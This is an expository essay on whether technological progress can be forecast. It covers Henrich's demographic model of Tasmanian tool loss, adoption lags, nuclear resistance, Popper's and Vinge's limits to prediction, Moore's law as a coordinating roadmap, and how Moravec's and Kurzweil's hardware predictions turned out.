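Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometers to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians had apparently once made a wider range. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years. Henrich thought the climate was unlikely to have caused this loss, because the people of Tierra del Fuego lived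 in a similar but colder place and made bone-tipped arrows, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

In his model, each generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most learners fall short, but a few do better than their teacher through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average skill z changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much the copies vary, and N is the number of people learning from one another. In a larger group, the luckiest learner is likely to do better. If N is too small, the best copy is worse than the original and the skill declines.

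Suppose α is eight times β for a difficult skill, such as making a barbed spear, and seven times β for an easier one. The difficult skill improves only in a group of more than about 1,700 learners, while the easier one needs about 600. If rising seas reduce the group from 4,000 to 1,000, people gradually lose the difficult skill but keep improving the easier one, though more slowly. This fits Henrich's reading of the record, in which bone tools disappeared while stone tools became slightly finer.

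Henrich's model implies a much weaker feedback from population to technology than Kremer's, in which twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. In Henrich's equation, doubling the group from 4,000 to 8,000 speeds up progress in the easier skill by 37 percent, but going from one billion to two billion speeds it up by only 5 percent. Through this mechanism, population size could therefore be decisive for a small island but hardly matter for a world already connected by the internet.

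Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected the argument. They pointed to studies in which people in small societies learn mainly from their parents. If everyone learned only from parents, or copied whatever most people did, population size would make no difference. They also argued that people whose skills are slipping can practice more, trade, or accept a smaller catch from the same nets instead of switching to simpler tools.

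Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that the original article had already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the most skilled person only some of the time, skills change more slowly, but the minimum group size stays the same. The effect disappears only if nobody ever copies a more skilled person, and then skills do not build up at all. This answers the objection about parents well. Even Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, had found that Henrich's model largely held up under more cautious assumptions, although a related model of early human culture did not.

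Defining complexity is harder. In Henrich's model, a skill is complex if it is difficult to copy. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, used the economist Herbert Simon's definition, based on how much a thing's parts depend on one another, and found that population size mattered much less.

The evidence from real societies is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complex ones. Several studies of other societies found no such relationship. Henrich and colleagues object that those studies counted only the people in each group, when they should have counted everyone who shares information, which may include people in neighboring groups.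 The objection is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test because nobody has recorded who learned from whom.

*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reports an experiment in which participants built paper planes after seeing earlier participants' designs. The planes improved over successive generations when participants saw one earlier design, but not when they saw two or four, possibly because they could not remember so much at once. The article also cites a review that disputes the Tasmanian decline, because Tasmanians went on making stone tools, clothes and canoes more complex than the simple bone tools they gave up. Other laboratory experiments have supported Henrich, so this one does not refute him, but it suggests that access to more ideas helps only if people have the attention to use them. Easier copying cannot remove that limit.

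### Why use lags behind invention

In his 1922 book *Social Change*, the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that inventions combine existing elements, so a society with more technology invents more. But he thought that laws, customs and institutions usually adjusted later, and he called the delay cultural lag. His main example was industrial accidents. Machinery injured growing numbers of American workers from about 1870, while the law still treated each injury as a private dispute with the employer. Most states introduced workers' compensation only after 1910.

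Ogburn's idea is useful but hard to measure, since someone has to decide which institution suits a new machine. It is easier to measure how long people take to start using a technology. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag was shorter for newer technologies, averaging more than a century for steamships and less than 20 years for personal computers.

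While the lag between invention and use is shrinking, technology in use improves faster than technology at the frontier. If the lag shrinks from 45 years to 15 over 60 years, users pass through 90 years' worth of inventions in that time, one and a half times the inventors' pace. Once the lag stops shrinking, users advance only as fast as inventors do. Some of the acceleration that people notice in daily life may therefore be a one-time gain.

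Comin and the economist Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up in how soon they adopted new technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they used them.

The electrification of factories shows that a clearly better technology can take decades to deliver its benefits. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882. According to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and did not supply half until about 1920.

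A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Owners at first replaced the engine with a big electric motor, which saved little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. These changes required new buildings and engineers who knew how to design them, so many owners sensibly waited until the old plant wore out. Productivity growth in manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s, and the economist Paul David attributed about half of the increase to electric motors.

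An economist in 1910 who extrapolated electricity's effect on productivity would have missed the later rise. The motors were available, but their effect depended on how quickly people rebuilt factories around them.

### Resistance and deliberate delay

People sometimes slow a technology on purpose. Austria built a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, but just over half of voters in a 1978 referendum opposed opening it, and it never produced electricity. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. France uses much the same technology and gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, so engineering alone can't explain the difference.

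Both public opposition and economics slowed nuclear power. American utilities eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, and they stopped ordering new ones before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand had already made reactors less attractive. The effects of opposition and cost are hard to separate, since lawsuits and stricter safety rules made reactors slower and more expensive to build.

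*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) offers a more ambitious explanation, that society regulates itself. Nuclear power's share of the world's energy grew much faster in the 1970s than the shares of coal, oil and gas had grown at a similar stage. Modis suggests that this rapid growth provoked the opposition to nuclear power, which then slowed it toward a normal rate. He expects society to restrain other runaway trends in the same way.

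Modis has little evidence for a self-regulating mechanism, although it is reasonable to think that very fast change provokes resistance. His theory gives no way to predict how fast is too fast, and the case of France shows that people can react very differently to the same technology. Later data also weaken another of his examples. He argued that American society had held traffic deaths near 24 per 100,000 people a year since the 1920s, and he attributed a decline after 1980 to a shift from cars to planes. The rate has since fallen to about half that level, although Americans now drive more miles per person than they did in 1980.

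AI companies can also slow themselves down. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It did so to improve security and alignment (making sure the model behaves as intended). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

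In "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of its length. The estimate comes from a model and could be well off, but there are good reasons to expect a small effect. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, so it can bring better methods to the delayed run, and its competitors have not stopped.

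A six-week delay can still be useful if the company spends it fixing a security problem. But one company's pause slows a whole field much less than the constraints on nuclear power did, because those affected nearly every builder in a country for decades. A pause would presumably have a much larger effect if it bound all leading developers and covered their research as well as their largest training runs.

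### One record, three futures

These influences complicate extrapolation because they can change a growth rate that has long looked constant. Suppose that a technology improves by 10 percent a year, compounded continuously, for 20 years, and becomes 7.4 times as good. The growth rate could then follow one of three paths. It could rise by 2 percent a year, from 10 percent to 10.2 percent and so on, because of better tools for learning and more researchers. It could stay at 10 percent. Or it could fall by 2 percent a year because of longer training, regulation and public resistance. The table shows the further improvement on each path.

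| Years after the first 20 | Rate rises | Rate stays constant | Rate falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 10 | 3.0-fold | 2.7-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 20 | 12-fold | 7.4-fold | 5.2-fold |
| 40 | 460-fold | 55-fold | 16-fold |

The three paths stay close for a decade, which is consistent with the success of cost forecasts over similar periods. After 40 years, the highest is about 29 times the lowest, although all three are identical for the first 20 years. More precise data from those 20 years would not help predict this gap, because its cause had not yet appeared.

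The effect on dates is just as large. If an application needs a further 1,000-fold improvement, it arrives after 43 years on the rising path, after 69 years on the constant path, and never on the falling path, where total further improvement can't exceed 148-fold. The same problem affects Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates, although a small change in the growth rate shifts them less because computing improves much faster.

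Noise in real data makes it hard to tell early which path the technology has taken. If the data are as noisy as solar module prices, about 15 percent a year, the rising path takes about 25 years to rise above the constant one by as much as a typical random deviation, and the falling path takes about 32 years to fall below it by as much. A forecaster who also watches the causes, such as the number of researchers, the length of their training, new regulations and the time between invention and use, may notice the change sooner.

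## Are there limits in principle to forecasting technology?

Nobody can describe a discovery before someone has made it, so forecasters can't know in detail what future technology will consist of. They may still be able to forecast a measured quantity, such as the cost of a calculation, because many different discoveries could lower it. The accuracy of such a forecast depends on how many people contribute to progress, whether one shock can affect them all, and how they react to the forecast.

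### Popper's argument

Karl Popper made the best-known case against predicting history in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He used "historicism" for theories that claim to find laws of historical development and use them to predict what comes next. Marxism was his main target, but Kurzweil's law also fits the description. The argument, which Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, has five steps:

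1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can tell us how our knowledge will grow.
3. We therefore can't predict the course of history.
4. It follows that no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. Historicism therefore fails, because such a theory is what it seeks.

Popper's argument against predicting history depends mostly on the claim that we can't predict the growth of knowledge, since it is hard to dispute that knowledge shapes history. He reasons that if we knew today what we will discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, nobody can have it now, but people can still correctly predict some of what will become known. For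 example, some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build it.

Popper also developed a more formal proof that no scientist or calculating machine can scientifically predict its own future results, and he extended it to whole societies. Even if the proof is correct, it doesn't rule out partial predictions. For example, a programmer can estimate fairly well how long a computer will take to calculate the next trillion digits of pi, even though nobody knows the digits until the computer has worked them out.

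The conclusion that history is unpredictable holds only for events that depend on particular discoveries. Popper accepted that economists can predict what would happen under stated conditions. He ruled out predicting developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. Taken literally, this restriction would rule out forecasting the price of computing, which depends heavily on new knowledge. But statistical forecasts of technology costs have worked reasonably well over a decade or two, so this part of his argument is too strong.

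Popper's doubts about laws of history are more convincing. Elsewhere in the book, he distinguished laws from trends and warned that a trend that had lasted thousands of years, such as population growth, could change within a decade. World population growth began to slow about ten years after the book appeared. Kurzweil's graphs also show a trend, and to predict how long it will last, he needs a theory of the conditions that sustain it.

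### The right number by the wrong method

Gordon Moore's first forecast shows that someone can predict a quantity without foreseeing the inventions behind it. In 1965 he predicted that a chip would hold about 65,000 components by 1975. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, points out that Moore expected manufacturers to achieve this without shrinking the components, which would have made the chips about the size of a miniature pizza.

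Manufacturers shrank the components instead. In 1975 Moore calculated that the number of components per chip had grown about 65,000-fold since 1960. Smaller components accounted for a factor of 32, larger chips for a factor of 20, and cleverer design for the remaining factor of about 100. He had predicted the growth well but largely misjudged how it would happen.

This kind of forecast works best when engineers have several ways to reach the same target, and is much less reliable when everything depends on one particular discovery. Kurzweil's date for human-level machines combines a forecast of hardware prices with a forecast that someone will find the right software. Popper's argument is a much stronger objection to the software forecast than to the hardware forecast.

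The British broadcaster James Burke raised a related objection in his 1978 television series *Connections*. He argued that inventors act on their own motives and on what they know at the time, so they can't foresee how others will combine their work, and he concluded that predicting the course of technology is mere conjecture. Joseph Marie Jacquard, for example, used punched cards in the early nineteenth century to weave patterned silk, and Herman Hollerith later used them to tabulate the 1890 US census. Hollerith's machines are the earliest on Kurzweil's chart of computing.

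But Burke also thought that innovation accelerates, because each new invention adds possible connections. Ten inventions can form 45 pairs, and 20 can form 190. So his view is compatible with Kurzweil's claim that the amount of progress is predictable even if its direction is not. Burke chose his examples in hindsight. They show that nobody could have foreseen the path from silk to computers, but not that cheaper calculation was unlikely to arrive by some other path.

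### Vinge's wall

Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, argued that forecasts will fail once minds greater than ours invent new technology. He compared this change to the rise of humans, who can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can imagine the results of an action before trying it. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows. Vinge expected machines to bring a similar speedup, after which models based on human inventors would no longer apply. He thought science fiction writers were the first to notice the problem, which they saw as "an opaque wall across the future".

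Vinge nevertheless said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, largely because computer hardware had improved so steadily. This is consistent with a limit to forecasting, because his forecast covers only the period in which people still do most of the inventing.

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil recalled that in the 1980s he had found it difficult to look beyond the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. He had since decided that people can think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about what follows. This is plausible for some predictions. A weak chess player can predict that a grandmaster will beat him, even though he can't predict her moves. But he knows the rules and that she wants to win, while we might not know what much more intelligent machines would be trying to achieve.

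Vinge's argument casts doubt on forecasts of quantities as well as forecasts of inventions. The laws of physics would still set limits, but a growth rate measured while people did the research might not apply once machines did it. Kurzweil based his formula for the growth of computing power on machines that people designed in the twentieth century. He used it to predict that $1,000 would buy as much computation as all human brains combined by about 2049, and that one cent would buy as much by 2059. By his own account, machines would have taken over much of the research long before those dates.

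### Molecules and companies

Kurzweil agrees that nobody can predict whether a single project will succeed. But in a published talk, he said that he could predict the cost of a unit of computing in 2010, or of sequencing one unit of DNA in 2012, and would probably be right (Kurzweil, 2006). He compared technology to a gas, in which the path of each molecule is unpredictable but the laws of thermodynamics predict very precisely how trillions of trillions of molecules behave together. In another talk, Kurzweil (2007) pointed to the price of a transistor, which had fallen smoothly through wars and recessions even though it depended on millions of people in thousands of companies.

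The analogy relies on averaging. If N contributors vary independently, their average varies only 1/√N as much as each of them does. A cubic centimeter of air contains about 25 billion billion molecules, so random variation in their average nearly disappears. With a thousand independent companies, the average would still vary about 3 percent as much as a single company does.

Shocks that affect every company do not average out. In the table, each company's yearly progress has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The last column assumes that a tenth of the variance comes from shared events, such as recessions.

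| Companies | Variation of the average, all independent | Variation of the average, with shared shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points | 30 points |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 100 | 3 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 9.5 |

With shared shocks, going from 100 companies to 10,000 makes the average hardly more predictable.

Real technologies fluctuate far more than a gas does. Transistor prices have typical yearly shocks of about 24 percent, and their chart looks smooth mainly because it uses a logarithmic scale. On a chart 20 centimeters tall that shows a hundred-millionfold fall in price, a 24 percent shock moves the line by less than 3 millimeters.

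Even perfect averaging would not keep the rate of progress constant. The energy of a gas in a sealed, insulated container can't change, so its temperature stays the same. No similar law fixes the average rate at which companies improve their products. When Dennard scaling ended around 2004, every chipmaker faced the same heat problem, and having more chipmakers would not have removed it.

Progress may also depend more on the best result than on the average, because customers buy the best product and rivals copy it. If 1,000 independent results follow the same bell curve, the best of them varies about a third as much as a single result, but roughly ten times as much as the average of all 1,000. The analogy with a gas also requires a stable measure. Gas pressure has a fixed definition, but the performance of an AI chip depends on the precision of the numbers in its calculations.

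Averaging helps least when a few firms account for most of the progress. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent reduce the variation only about as much as 3.3 equal firms would. More than 20 companies made the most advanced logic chips around 2002. By 2020 only three did, and all three bought their most advanced lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Competition still gives some protection. When Intel's 10-nanometer manufacturing process was delayed by about three years, Taiwan's TSMC overtook it and the most advanced chips kept improving.

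A single organization can also make smooth progress if it takes many small steps. *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems* (Shiltsev, 2011) describes how physicists improved the Tevatron, a particle collider near Chicago. About 30 changes over a decade raised its luminosity, which determines how often particles collide, by an average of 14 percent each and 50-fold in total. From 2002 to 2007, luminosity doubled about every 1.4 years. After that, the doubling time rose to about six years.

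Fusion research shows the danger of depending on one large project. According to Shiltsev, the main measure of a fusion reactor's performance doubled about every 1.7 years between 1969 and 1999, slightly faster than the number of transistors on a chip. Over the next 20 years, reactors of the same general type hardly improved on their records, whereas the earlier trend would have produced a 4,000-fold gain. Researchers were waiting for ITER, an international reactor that its partners had hoped to start in 2016 and later postponed to 2034.

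### How a forecast became a timetable

Coordination can make progress regular without any averaging. Trains run at regular times because everyone on the railway follows the same timetable, and the chip industry came to use Moore's law in a similar way.

Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts, after Oedipus, who fulfilled a prophecy by trying to escape it (Philosophy by the Way, 2019). The sociologist Robert Merton coined the more familiar term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) calls Moore's law a key example. Moore came to hold a similar view, saying that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

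Flamm suggests that competition kept chip companies at the pace of Moore's law until the end of the 1980s. Each company expected its rivals to introduce better chips on schedule, so it had to keep up, even if it would have earned more had the whole industry moved at a different pace.

In the 1990s, American companies turned this expectation into an explicit plan. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, materials and testing equipment from different suppliers at the same time. Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, describe a workshop that Moore chaired in November 1992, where about 200 people from companies, universities and government agencies worked out what the industry would need over the next 15 years.

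When planners updated the semiconductor roadmap in 1994, they assumed that chip complexity would keep quadrupling every three years for another 15 years. Many experts doubted this, but the planners could not agree on how progress would slow, so they kept Moore's law as the default. The roadmap became international in 1998 and continued until 2016, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan.

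Targets of this kind produce an exponential trend if engineers meet them at regular intervals. Each generation of lithography typically made a chip's smallest features about 30 percent smaller, which halved the area of each component. Shiltsev offers the same explanation for many other fields. If a team aims for a gain of m percent at each step, performance after n steps is (1 + m/100)^n times the original. Thirty gains of 14 percent multiply performance by 51, close to the Tevatron's result.

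This explains the shape of the curve but not the team's success. A runner can resolve to run 14 percent faster every year, but she will soon fail. The explanation also requires each step to take the same amount of time. If each gain of 14 percent takes longer than the last, growth is slower than exponential.

A forecast can also undermine itself, making it what Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". If customers expect a much better computer next year, for example, they may put off buying one now. The manufacturer then has less money to develop next year's model.

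### Industry expectations or something deeper?

Randy Isaac, the head of basic science at IBM, described Moore's law as "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil rejected this in the 2001 essay because he sees Moore's law as one example of the law of accelerating returns. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* describes a similar disagreement. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of Wired, attributes the law to the materials of microelectronics. Brock compares it to a law passed by Congress, and says leading companies agreed to maintain Moore's law because it helped them coordinate.

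Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes a test that could in principle settle the question. A prophecy is self-fulfilling only if a different belief would have led to a different result. The ideal experiment would need two separate chip industries, identical except that one expected progress to double every two years and the other every four. Isaac would be wrong if both improved at the same rate, but the expectation would clearly matter if each followed its own forecast.

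Biggs adds that in a self-fulfilling prophecy, the people involved must not realize that their belief is producing the result. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but they know this, so keeping left is a convention instead. The roadmap was closer to a convention by this definition, since the engineers who wrote it knew they were coordinating.

We have only rough historical substitutes for the ideal experiment. The best evidence for Kurzweil is that computing improved quickly before Moore stated his law. In William Nordhaus's data, performance per dollar was already doubling about every year and a half between 1945 and 1965, and progress then slowed until about 1985. The expectation created by Moore's law can't have caused the earlier progress, and progress did not visibly speed up after he stated the law. But this evidence covers only the two decades after the Second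 World War, because earlier progress was very slow. Moore's law could also have begun to set the pace later.

The industry sometimes moved faster than its own forecasts. In 1975 Moore expected the number of components on a chip to double every two years, but on memory chips it doubled about every 18 months. Flamm reports that manufacturers introduced one generation a year earlier than planned in the 1994 roadmap. In the 1999 roadmap, the industry planned to return to a slower three-year cycle, but the next generation arrived after two years. These cases count against the idea that published targets alone controlled the pace. But Flamm notes that announcing a faster cycle in the 1990s may have persuaded suppliers to speed up. He thinks it may be impossible to separate this effect from others, such as growing competition from Korea and Taiwan.

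Expectations were also not enough to overcome physical limits, as the missed clock speeds in the industry's 2002 roadmap show. Progress also required better tools. The Shape of Code's *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* (2022) largely agrees with Isaac, but argues that the law would have stalled in the early 1980s, at about 150,000 transistors per chip, without software that automated design. Until then, a chip with twice as many transistors had required twice as many engineers. Using computers to design better chips is the feedback that Kurzweil describes. Vinge thought that if engineers failed to automate design, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Progress did slow around then, but mainly because of heat, so we can infer little from the slowdown about whether automation had failed.

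The two explanations are therefore compatible. Shared expectations probably made new generations of chips arrive more regularly, while physics, better tools and growing markets made the targets achievable. Those underlying causes could be specific to transistors, so Kurzweil's broader claim needs evidence from other fields. Shiltsev finds that the energy of particle accelerators doubled about every 3.6 years between 1930 and 1990, a trend that began long before Moore's law. But accelerator builders also aimed to beat earlier machines by a multiple, so this case doesn't distinguish the effect of goals from that of underlying causes either.

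The end of the roadmap in 2016 is a poor test of Isaac's view, which implies that progress should become less regular without a shared plan. Shrinking transistors had already become much harder and more expensive by then, so even a clear slowdown after 2016 could be due to those difficulties rather than the loss of a shared timetable.

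## How did Moravec's and Kurzweil's dated predictions turn out?

Moravec's forecasts of computer hardware came true roughly on time, and some early. Kurzweil's were too optimistic, partly because his estimate of the brain's computation was 200 times Moravec's. Independent judges have also rated Kurzweil's wider predictions far lower than he did. But his best-known forecast, human-level AI by 2029, is still open, and it looks much more plausible now than when he made it in 1999.

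### From the retina to the brain

To estimate how powerful a computer would have to be to do the work of a human brain, Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He already knew how to program something similar, because robots also have to find edges and movement in images. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned in four steps:

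1. About a million nerve fibers leave the retina. Each one signals edges or movement in a small part of the image about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections per second.
2. A computer-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.
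4. If the price of computing keeps falling at its recent rate, a $1,000 computer will be this powerful in the 2020s.

The third step is the weakest, because it assumes that all brain tissue does as much computation for its size as the retina. By Moravec's figures, the brain has 100 billion neurons and the retina 100 million, so scaling by the number of neurons would have given only 10^12. But even a hundredfold error would move the date by less than seven years if price-performance doubles every year, as Moravec thought it was doing in the late 1990s.

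Moravec compared his figure for the brain's computing power with that of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's specialized chips did the work of a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, but this is weak support for the figure, since a tenth or a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

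Moravec's estimate had grown over the years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled starting in the 1970s with 10^12, based on the number of switching operations in the brain. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he based the estimate on the retina.

| Forecast made | Operations per second | Expected hardware | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars, in about ten years | Nobody funded it |
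| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer in about 20 years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | Reached in 1996 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | A $10 million supercomputer before 2010 | Reached by 2004, for about $6 million |
| 1988 | 10^13 | A $1,000 personal computer by 2030 | Graphics cards reached it in 2017 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer in the 2020s | AI chips reached it around 2025 |

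Moravec's forecast from the late 1970s came true almost literally. The first computer to do a trillion calculations per second was ASCI Red, at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Virginia Tech later built a $6 million machine by linking 1,100 Apple computers.

Moravec slightly misremembered his 1988 forecast. In 2004 he recalled predicting a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030, but the book made the bolder prediction of a $1,000 one by 2030. He also recalled scaling up from the retina by the number of neurons, but the book's figures imply a factor of 10,000, while his later neuron counts give 1,000 and the ratio of volumes gives 100,000. His target rose tenfold between the two books, but the date for a $1,000 machine stayed much the same because computing had improved faster in the 1990s than he had assumed.

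Whether computers have now met the 1998 target depends on what counts as an operation. Per $1,000 of price, the average AI chip of late 2025 fell just short of the target on 16-bit numbers and exceeded it on 8-bit numbers. The general-purpose processor in a $1,000 computer does a few hundred thousand MIPS, several hundred times below the target. Counting the AI chips seems fair, since finding edges in images is the kind of repetitive work they do well, and Moravec counted Deep Blue's specialized chips.

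His memory forecast was much less accurate. He assumed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons), or 100,000 gigabytes in total. A $1,000 computer today typically has 16 or 32 gigabytes of working memory, thousands of times less.

### Did AI lack hardware or theory?

Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough for human-level intelligence. He believed the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, and joked that these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

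In *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec attributed the slow progress to what he called "the long stall". From 1960 to 1990, the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS, roughly the brainpower of an insect. Computing became far cheaper, but budgets shrank just as fast, from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Then researchers' computers improved about a hundredfold in seven years, and programs began to read text, recognize speech and steer cars across the country. Because these advances all came just as the hardware improved, faster computers were probably a major cause, though better methods of learning from examples also helped.

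In chess, better programming made up for a 10,000-fold difference in search speed. In 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a grandmaster-level performance. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions per second, whereas Deep Blue had examined about 200 million.

For AI as a whole, the evidence since 2010 favors Moravec. Neural networks, which researchers had studied for decades, became far more capable once graphics chips made it practical to train large ones. New designs also mattered, especially the 2017 transformer, the basis of today's language models. But nobody has found a program that would give a 1970s computer anything like general human ability.

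Moravec's 10^14 operations per second was an estimate for running a humanlike mind, and developing one takes far more computation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. A computer doing 10^14 operations per second would need more than 6,000 years to do that many. Moravec partly anticipated this difference, as he expected manufacturers to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside the robots and then copy the results into every machine. Even such a computer would have needed about six years to train GPT-4.

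Moravec misjudged the economics more seriously. In 1998 he thought it unlikely that anyone would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available for less. He concluded that AI would have to wait until a brain's worth of computing cost about $1,000. But a company can run many copies of a trained model and sell its services to millions of people, so developers have spent billions of dollars on hardware instead of waiting for it to become cheap.

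### Machines or minds?

In *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that a $10 million machine would have the computing power necessary for human-level AI by 2010. Some critics say he predicted human-level AI itself by that year and was simply wrong, but his defenders correctly reply that this prediction was only about hardware.

Finney (1999), in *Re: Hans Moravec*, a post to a mailing list, complained that Moravec had delayed AI by ten to thirty years in about a decade. He was comparing the hardware dates in *Mind Children* (1988), 2010 and 2030, with Moravec's later date of 2040 for human-level intelligence. But the book also included forecasts about intelligence. One heading was "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. The book also described a robot that would work alongside people in half a century, about 2038, with far better reasoning than ours and comparable senses and movement.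 Measured against these forecasts, the delay was closer to two to twelve years.

By 1999 Moravec was allowing some time between the arrival of powerful enough hardware and the arrival of machine intelligence. In *Rise of the Robots* he wrote that personal computers would have to become a million times as powerful to match a brain, which would take 30 or 40 years "at the present pace". A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings, so at his own rate of one doubling a year it would take only about 20 years.

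The same article predicted that by 2010, robots the size of people, with 5,000 MIPS and the mental ability of a lizard, would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Later generations would be mentally comparable to mice, at 100,000 MIPS, and then monkeys, at 5 million MIPS, and robots would reach human level by 2040. Ordinary desktop computers passed 5,000 MIPS several years before 2010, but the robots in people's homes that year were mostly small vacuum cleaners.

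Programs learned to write essays and software before robots could reliably tidy a room, so AI did not follow Moravec's predicted progression from lizard to mouse to monkey. Training data is probably one reason, since the internet contained trillions of words but no comparable record of how to handle objects. Moravec had said he would be proved wrong if machines still lacked a skill after they had enough computing power to match a whole brain. Household work is the best candidate so far, though it is too early to say that it is such a skill.

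### Kurzweil's larger brain

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by counting connections. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second for each connection:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

Kurzweil's estimate works out to 200,000 calculations per second for each neuron, compared with 1,000 in Moravec's. Moravec asked how much computing an efficient program would need to get the same results as the brain, while Kurzweil counted the activity of the connections between neurons. Moravec's question was better for predicting when useful AI would arrive. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to produce each token (a word or part of a word) needs about 200 billion operations per token. At 50 tokens per second, that is 10^13 operations per second, which is below both estimates.

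In his 1999 book, Kurzweil expected a computer to match the brain by 2019. He gave its price as $1,000 in the book's timeline, part of which appears in *Some of Kurzweil's predictions in 1999 about 2019*, but as $4,000 in the chapter on 2019. In his 2001 essay, he moved the $1,000 machine to 2023 and expected the same power to cost one cent by 2037.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2019 was far too high. The blog post *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) concludes that he was wrong by a factor of about 1,000, because an Apple iMac Pro costing more than $10,000 did only 11 trillion calculations per second. Graphics cards make a fairer comparison, because Kurzweil expected neural networks to do most of the computing. About $6,000, or $4,000 in 1999 dollars, would have bought five of Nvidia's best gaming cards of 2019. Together they did 67 trillion calculations per second on 32-bit numbers,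 still 300 times fewer than he predicted.

The 2023 forecast failed too. In late 2025, $1,000 worth of the average AI chip was about 230 times slower at 16-bit precision than Kurzweil's estimate for the human brain. If price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years, chips will close that gap around 2039. Kurzweil gave a more favorable figure in an interview in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), saying that Nvidia's latest chip performs half a trillion calculations per second per dollar. By that measure, $1,000 buys a fortieth of the computing power he estimates for the brain.

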